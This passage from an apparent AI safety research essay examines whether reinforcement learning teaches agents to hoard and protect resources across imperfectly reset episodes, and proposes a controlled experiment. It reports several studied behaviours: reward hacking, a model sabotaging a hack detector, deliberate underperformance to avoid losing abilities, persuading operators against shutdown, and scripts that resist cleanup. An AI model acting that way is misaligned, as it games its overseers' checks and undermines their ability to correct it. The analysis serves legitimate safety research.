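The most modest prediction is that models learn habits tied to particular tools. The policy-gradient formula does not require a model to form a concept of a resource, so an agent that scored well by opening a certain cache folder may learn only to open that folder. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests as "skip" without reasoning about how it is scored. Such a habit should fade if engineers rename the folder or change the test software. It could still do a lot of harm, because many real systems use the same command lines, package registries and version-control software.

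A more worrying prediction is that models learn a general tendency to gather access, computing power and saved work. These help with most tasks, so a model with this one tendency could earn as much reward as a model with hundreds of separate habits, and the tendency would also work with unfamiliar tools. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that reinforcement learning could produce goals that extend well beyond the training tasks, and that a capable model would probably acquire resources to pursue them.

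In one experiment, an agent earned reward by opening boxes, each of which required a key. Training had more boxes than keys, so every key was useful. In testing, there were more keys than boxes, and the agent kept collecting keys it could not use. It clearly went on gathering a resource that had stopped helping, but a narrow habit of picking up keys would explain this as well as a general tendency to acquire resources would.

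Other evidence that models learn to gather resources in general is also ambiguous. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) cites research in which more reinforcement learning made a language model more likely to express a desire for wealth or to try to persuade its operator not to shut it off. That research measured the model's statements rather than its actions. *Let It Flow* describes ROME's cryptocurrency mining as one of several "instrumental side effects" of training, but the tasks did not require mining, so it is unclear what goal the mining served.

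The remaining prediction is that models come to care about scoring well. Tasks and tools vary during training, but every episode ends with a score, so a model that worked out what the grader rewards and pursued that could score well on any task. It would gather resources only if it expected them to raise a score, so it might ignore a spare account that a model with a general habit of gathering resources would take. Whether it would leave resources for a later episode depends on which episodes' scores it cares about.

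### Fitness-seeking and later episodes

*Fitness-Seekers*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses "fitness-seeking" for a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation. The term excludes fixed tricks, such as skipping tests, and scheming, in which a model performs well only as a means to some long-term goal. Redwood argues that fitness-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that works across many tasks and needs no reasoning about a more distant aim.

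| Motive | What the model wants | Would it value a later episode? |
|---|---|---|
| Return on the action | Credit for the action it is taking now | Only if that credit includes later rewards |
| Reward on the episode | A high score for the current episode | No |
| Zero-sum reward | A higher score than other attempts at the task | No, and it might sabotage them |
| Influence in deployment | To be the model that developers select and use | Yes, if the episode affects that choice |
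| Reward beyond the episode | High scores for other copies of itself too | Yes |

The answer depends largely on what counts as an episode. Redwood Research defines it as the set of actions that share a reward, which is close to Carlsmith's incentivized episode. By this definition, ten tasks with one joint score are a single episode. A model that sought reward on the episode would look after a workspace through all ten tasks and stop after the tenth. If each task were scored separately, the model would have no reason to leave anything for the next one.

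A model that sought influence in deployment would be harder to detect. It might give up reward to be selected, and it would have a reason to hide any resources it had collected. Redwood warns that developers who keep removing visibly reward-seeking models may end up with influence-seeking ones instead.

A model that wanted high scores for all its copies would have the most direct reason to leave useful files behind. Training on isolated episodes might not remove this motive, or any other inclination to help later episodes, but acting on it would lower the model's reward if files persisted and each episode were scored separately.

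Motives could also change after training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how one copy of a deployed model might adopt an ambitious long-term goal, perhaps by chance, and pass it on through memory files, shared code or message channels. Long-term goals might become more common this way because a model that cares only about its current score has little reason to spread that concern. Redwood describes its analysis as speculative, and the mechanism requires later copies to adopt a goal they have only read about. It is therefore a reason to monitor shared memory, but it isn't evidence about what training teaches.

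The little direct evidence on how far ahead models look suggests that they focus on the current episode. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that as o3's reinforcement learning went on, models reasoned more about graders and oversight and increasingly searched their environment for a grader they assumed was there. In one quoted passage, the model tries to work out how to maximise its final reward and adds, "But we only care about grade for this conversation." One passage can't show how far ahead the model looks in general, but it is what one would expect from training that scores each conversation separately.

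### From a leftover file to a general motive

The argument that carry-over teaches models to acquire and protect resources has five steps, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Something survives a reset. Planted files can establish this, and OpenAI's package registry is a well-documented case.
2. The policy encounters it. Logs of what each attempt read can establish this, as they did for the registry.
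3. Training reinforces using it. Attempts that use leftovers should score higher than others in their group, and use should become more common during training. Use should not rise in an otherwise identical run without leftovers. The *Arctic-SWE* run comes close, although its leftovers came from the environment's builders.
4. Training reinforces creating it. Creation should become more common when the creator gets credit for later rewards, but not when everything is the same except that credit. Luo and colleagues established this for notes that their designers wanted. Nobody seems to have established it for a leak.
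5. The behaviour generalises. A model with frozen weights should gather more in an unfamiliar setting than a twin that trained with clean resets. There appears to be no published test of this.

An agent could develop a tendency to acquire things without step 4. If it repeatedly gains from looking for leftover passwords, it may learn to look for access in general, even if it never leaves anything for others. It is less likely to develop a tendency to preserve things this way, because it would never have been rewarded for making anything last.

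A general tendency to gather resources could also arise without carry-over between episodes, since extra access and computing power can raise the score within one episode. A model's hoarding of logins therefore does not prove that resets were faulty. The message board that OpenAI's agents rebuilt in July is similarly inconclusive, because no comparable model had trained without one.

### How far rewarded exploits spread

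The reward-hacking experiments below offer indirect evidence about step 5. They measure how far a behaviour can spread after training has rewarded it in one kind of task. They don't test carry-over itself, because none of them varied what survived a reset.

#### The Anthropic result

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model about three ways to cheat on coding tests, either by training it on synthetic documents or by describing the exploits in its prompt. One exploit ended the program before any test could fail. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on real Anthropic coding environments where the exploits worked.

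As the model learned to cheat, it also became worse on tests unrelated to passing code. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on their own project's code, it tried in 12% of cases to weaken a tool for detecting reward hacking.

This sabotage is relevant to carry-over because the tool would not have scored the episode in which the model weakened it. The model may have been trying to protect future cheating, but it may also have been acting like the untrustworthy AIs described in its training text, without aiming for any particular later reward.

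After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved as an agent. Preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable all worked better. The last method, called inoculation prompting, reduced misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated almost all the time. This suggests that misbehaviour spreads partly because of how the model interprets cheating. If so, an agent that keeps a file with permission may learn something different from one that keeps the same file against instructions.

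#### Replications and failures

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an independent replication in an open-source environment, with four or five training runs in each setting. Reward hacking again increased misalignment, and inoculation prompting and environments that the model couldn't exploit both reduced it. Synthetic documents did not give the same protection, even though tests suggested that the model had come to believe their claims.

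Other models learned to cheat without becoming more broadly misaligned. Redwood Research trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a wide range of coding environments, where the models discovered exploits through reward alone. Both scored about zero for misalignment on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six tests, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed one test, as it had before the training. Both were capable of such misalignment, since they developed it when researchers trained them directly on bad examples. One possible explanation is that documents or prompts about cheating make a model more likely to treat its exploits as a single bad trait, while discovering them one at a time does not.

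One test of Redwood's gpt-oss-120b model is unusually relevant to resource acquisition, because the model could speed up a calculation by using more processors than it was allowed. It cheated more often on this test as training went on, even though the test was not part of its training. But it mostly cheated by computing results before the timer started, not by taking processors. This helps within a single episode, so the result fits a model that looks for ways to raise its score at least as well as one that gathers computing power for its own sake. In other unfamiliar tests, the model often tried one exploit and gave up, which is better explained by a collection of learned tricks.

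How far exploits spread also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a library of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. After fine-tuning on some of these exploits, Qwen models used the others more often only if the prompt told them to cheat, while gpt-oss models did so with or without that instruction. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that hacking learned in its environment carried over robustly to unfamiliar domains.

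#### Models that have learned rules

If training rewards hoarding, a rule against it may not prevent the model from learning to hoard. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested a similar conflict in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The original model, without the constitution training, went from cheating in 3% of attempts on one set of impossible tasks to 38%. The models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat, and monitoring software caught a smaller share of their cheating. They still cheated less than the original model on short text tasks unlike the coding environments, so the earlier training retained some effect.

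In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. In the models with a constitution, 92% of harmful answers came after an argument that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% in the original model. A model with a rule against keeping unneeded access might learn to produce similar arguments, such as that a spare login doesn't count as access.

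#### Measuring attention to the grader

The best evidence for score-seeking comes from changing what a model believes about its grader. Højmark and colleagues took two copies of a model and trained them on synthetic documents with opposite claims. One copy read that the grader preferred one style of code and that another authority, such as the company's leadership, preferred a different style. The other copy read the reverse. The measure, which they call the grader gap, is

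(how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy uses it).

The gap would be about zero for a model that ignored both authorities and 100 percentage points for one that always followed the grader. For one coding style, the average gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version Redwood trained to cheat. The gap rose much less for Kimi K2.5. It also tended to grow over an OpenAI o3 training run, while the gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed close to zero.

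Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model more responsive to what it thinks the grader wants. The method doesn't distinguish a model that wants a high score for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. It also doesn't show whether the model cares about later episodes, but a small change could test this. One copy of the model would read that the next episode's grader rewards inherited caches, and the other copy would read that it penalises them. If caches didn't affect the current score and the two copies still built them at different rates, they would be taking the next episode into account.

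### Protecting a process, a file or an account

Training can reward an agent for protecting something only if the thing is at risk, the protection works and the agent gets credit for the benefit. Let p be the chance of losing a resource without protection and q the chance of losing it with protection. If losing the resource lowers the reward by L and protecting it costs c, protection changes the expected reward by

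(p − q)·L − c.

Suppose an automatic cleanup has a 20% chance of stopping a test server before the agent needs it, which would lower the reward by 0.3. The agent can write a script that always restarts the server, but doing so reduces the reward by 0.01. Writing the script therefore raises the expected reward by 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.01 = 0.05. Once the agent has used the server for the last time, losing it no longer affects the reward, so writing the script would only lower the reward by 0.01.

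The same formula applies between tasks that share a return. Protection is pointless if nothing is ever deleted (p and q are both 0) or if a reset deletes everything whatever the agent does (p and q are both 1). An agent gains from protecting its files or processes only when the reset is unreliable and the agent can influence what survives. An incomplete reset could therefore teach more resistance to cleanup than no reset.

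An agent may keep protecting things after doing so stops being useful. The weights don't change once training ends, so a model that has learned to write restart scripts will probably keep writing them in familiar settings, even if it has no desire to survive. A model that has learned to gather resources in general might also protect an unfamiliar one, such as a spare account in a booking system. If it cared only about the current score, it should stop protecting the account after its last chance to use it, whereas a model that wanted influence in deployment might protect anything that helped it stay in use.

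*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) gives a theoretical argument for expecting self-protection in new situations. It assumes that an agent has learned one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training, and proves that the agent is then likely to avoid shutdown when given a new choice about it. The result concerns the agent's own shutdown, not the survival of its files, but training rewards can be similarly ambiguous about resources. If a running server always helped in training, the rewards would be consistent with both "finish the task" and "keep the server running". The proof doesn't apply to a model that has learned only a set of habits, because such a model has no goal of the required kind.

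OpenAI has observed something like self-protection in o3. In one test, the model learned that if it scored too well, its developers would remove some of its abilities and not deploy it. According to OpenAI, the model deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of samples late in its capabilities training and in 10.8% by the time of release. OpenAI thinks concern about deployment or the loss of abilities was at least part of the reason. There is no sign that carry-over from earlier episodes contributed, and the increase came after the part of training that OpenAI studied most closely.

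### An experiment with three kinds of reset

To find out what carry-over itself teaches, researchers would have to vary the resets and keep everything else the same. They could train copies of one model on the same series of coding tasks, with the same number of attempts and updates, under three conditions:

- Full reset: every task starts in a new sandbox.
- Partial reset: a cleanup between tasks removes processes, accounts and most files, but misses some folders.
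- No reset: files, processes and accounts all remain.

Each condition would need two versions, one that scores each task separately and one that gives agents credit for later tasks in the series. With separate scores, the simplest algorithms should teach agents to search for leftovers but not to create them. If agents learned to create them anyway, something else would be rewarding that behaviour.

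Leftovers would also make some tasks easier, so models trained with them might differ from the others because they had succeeded more often. To check this, the researchers could add a group whose sandboxes contain leftovers copied from another run. These agents would find as much useful material as agents that inherit their own leftovers, but nothing they left behind would reach their own later tasks.

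The researchers would then freeze the weights and test the models in a new environment with different tools, such as an office booking system. Each test would offer the agent a spare login, extra storage or a chance to keep a job running. Compared with the full-reset model, the predictions for a model that trained with leftovers are:

| Test | Narrow habits | General gathering | Seeking a score for the current series |
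|---|---|---|---|
| The login may help with a later task in the series | No difference | Takes it more often | Takes it more often |
| The agent has finished its last scored task | No difference | Still takes it more often | No difference |
| The grader deducts points for unneeded access | No difference | Takes it more often unless the penalty is large | No difference |
| The old coding tools are back, but leftovers no longer help | Repeats the old habit | Gathers more | No difference |

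A score-seeking model might not believe that its last scored task was over. Redwood suggests that some fitness-seekers would behave as if they were in training no matter how strong the evidence that they weren't. Synthetic documents like those Højmark and colleagues used might be more convincing than a line in the prompt.

Partial resets can also test whether a habit of keeping files spreads to other kinds of resources. Cleanup in this condition always removes accounts, so agents can't benefit from an old one during training. If they still kept more accounts than the full-reset model in the new environment, the habit would have spread. They should also be the most likely to protect things from cleanup, because this is the only condition where an agent can gain by moving files to a safer place.

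The experiment would need several training runs per condition, because two runs with identical settings can produce quite different models. Suppose the full-reset models take the spare login 10% of the time and the no-reset models 20%. If these rates had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points across runs within a condition, the experiment would need about 6 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it would need about 17. Testing a single pair of models thousands of times would not make up for having too few runs.

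A small open model would keep the cost down, but a negative result might mean only that the model was too weak to generalise. The experiment also needs to run the same tests on a baseline, the model before reinforcement learning. If the baseline gathers as many resources as all the trained versions, the tendency to gather them probably came from pretraining. If every trained version gathers more than the baseline by the same amount, reinforcement learning increased the tendency, but carry-over between episodes did not.
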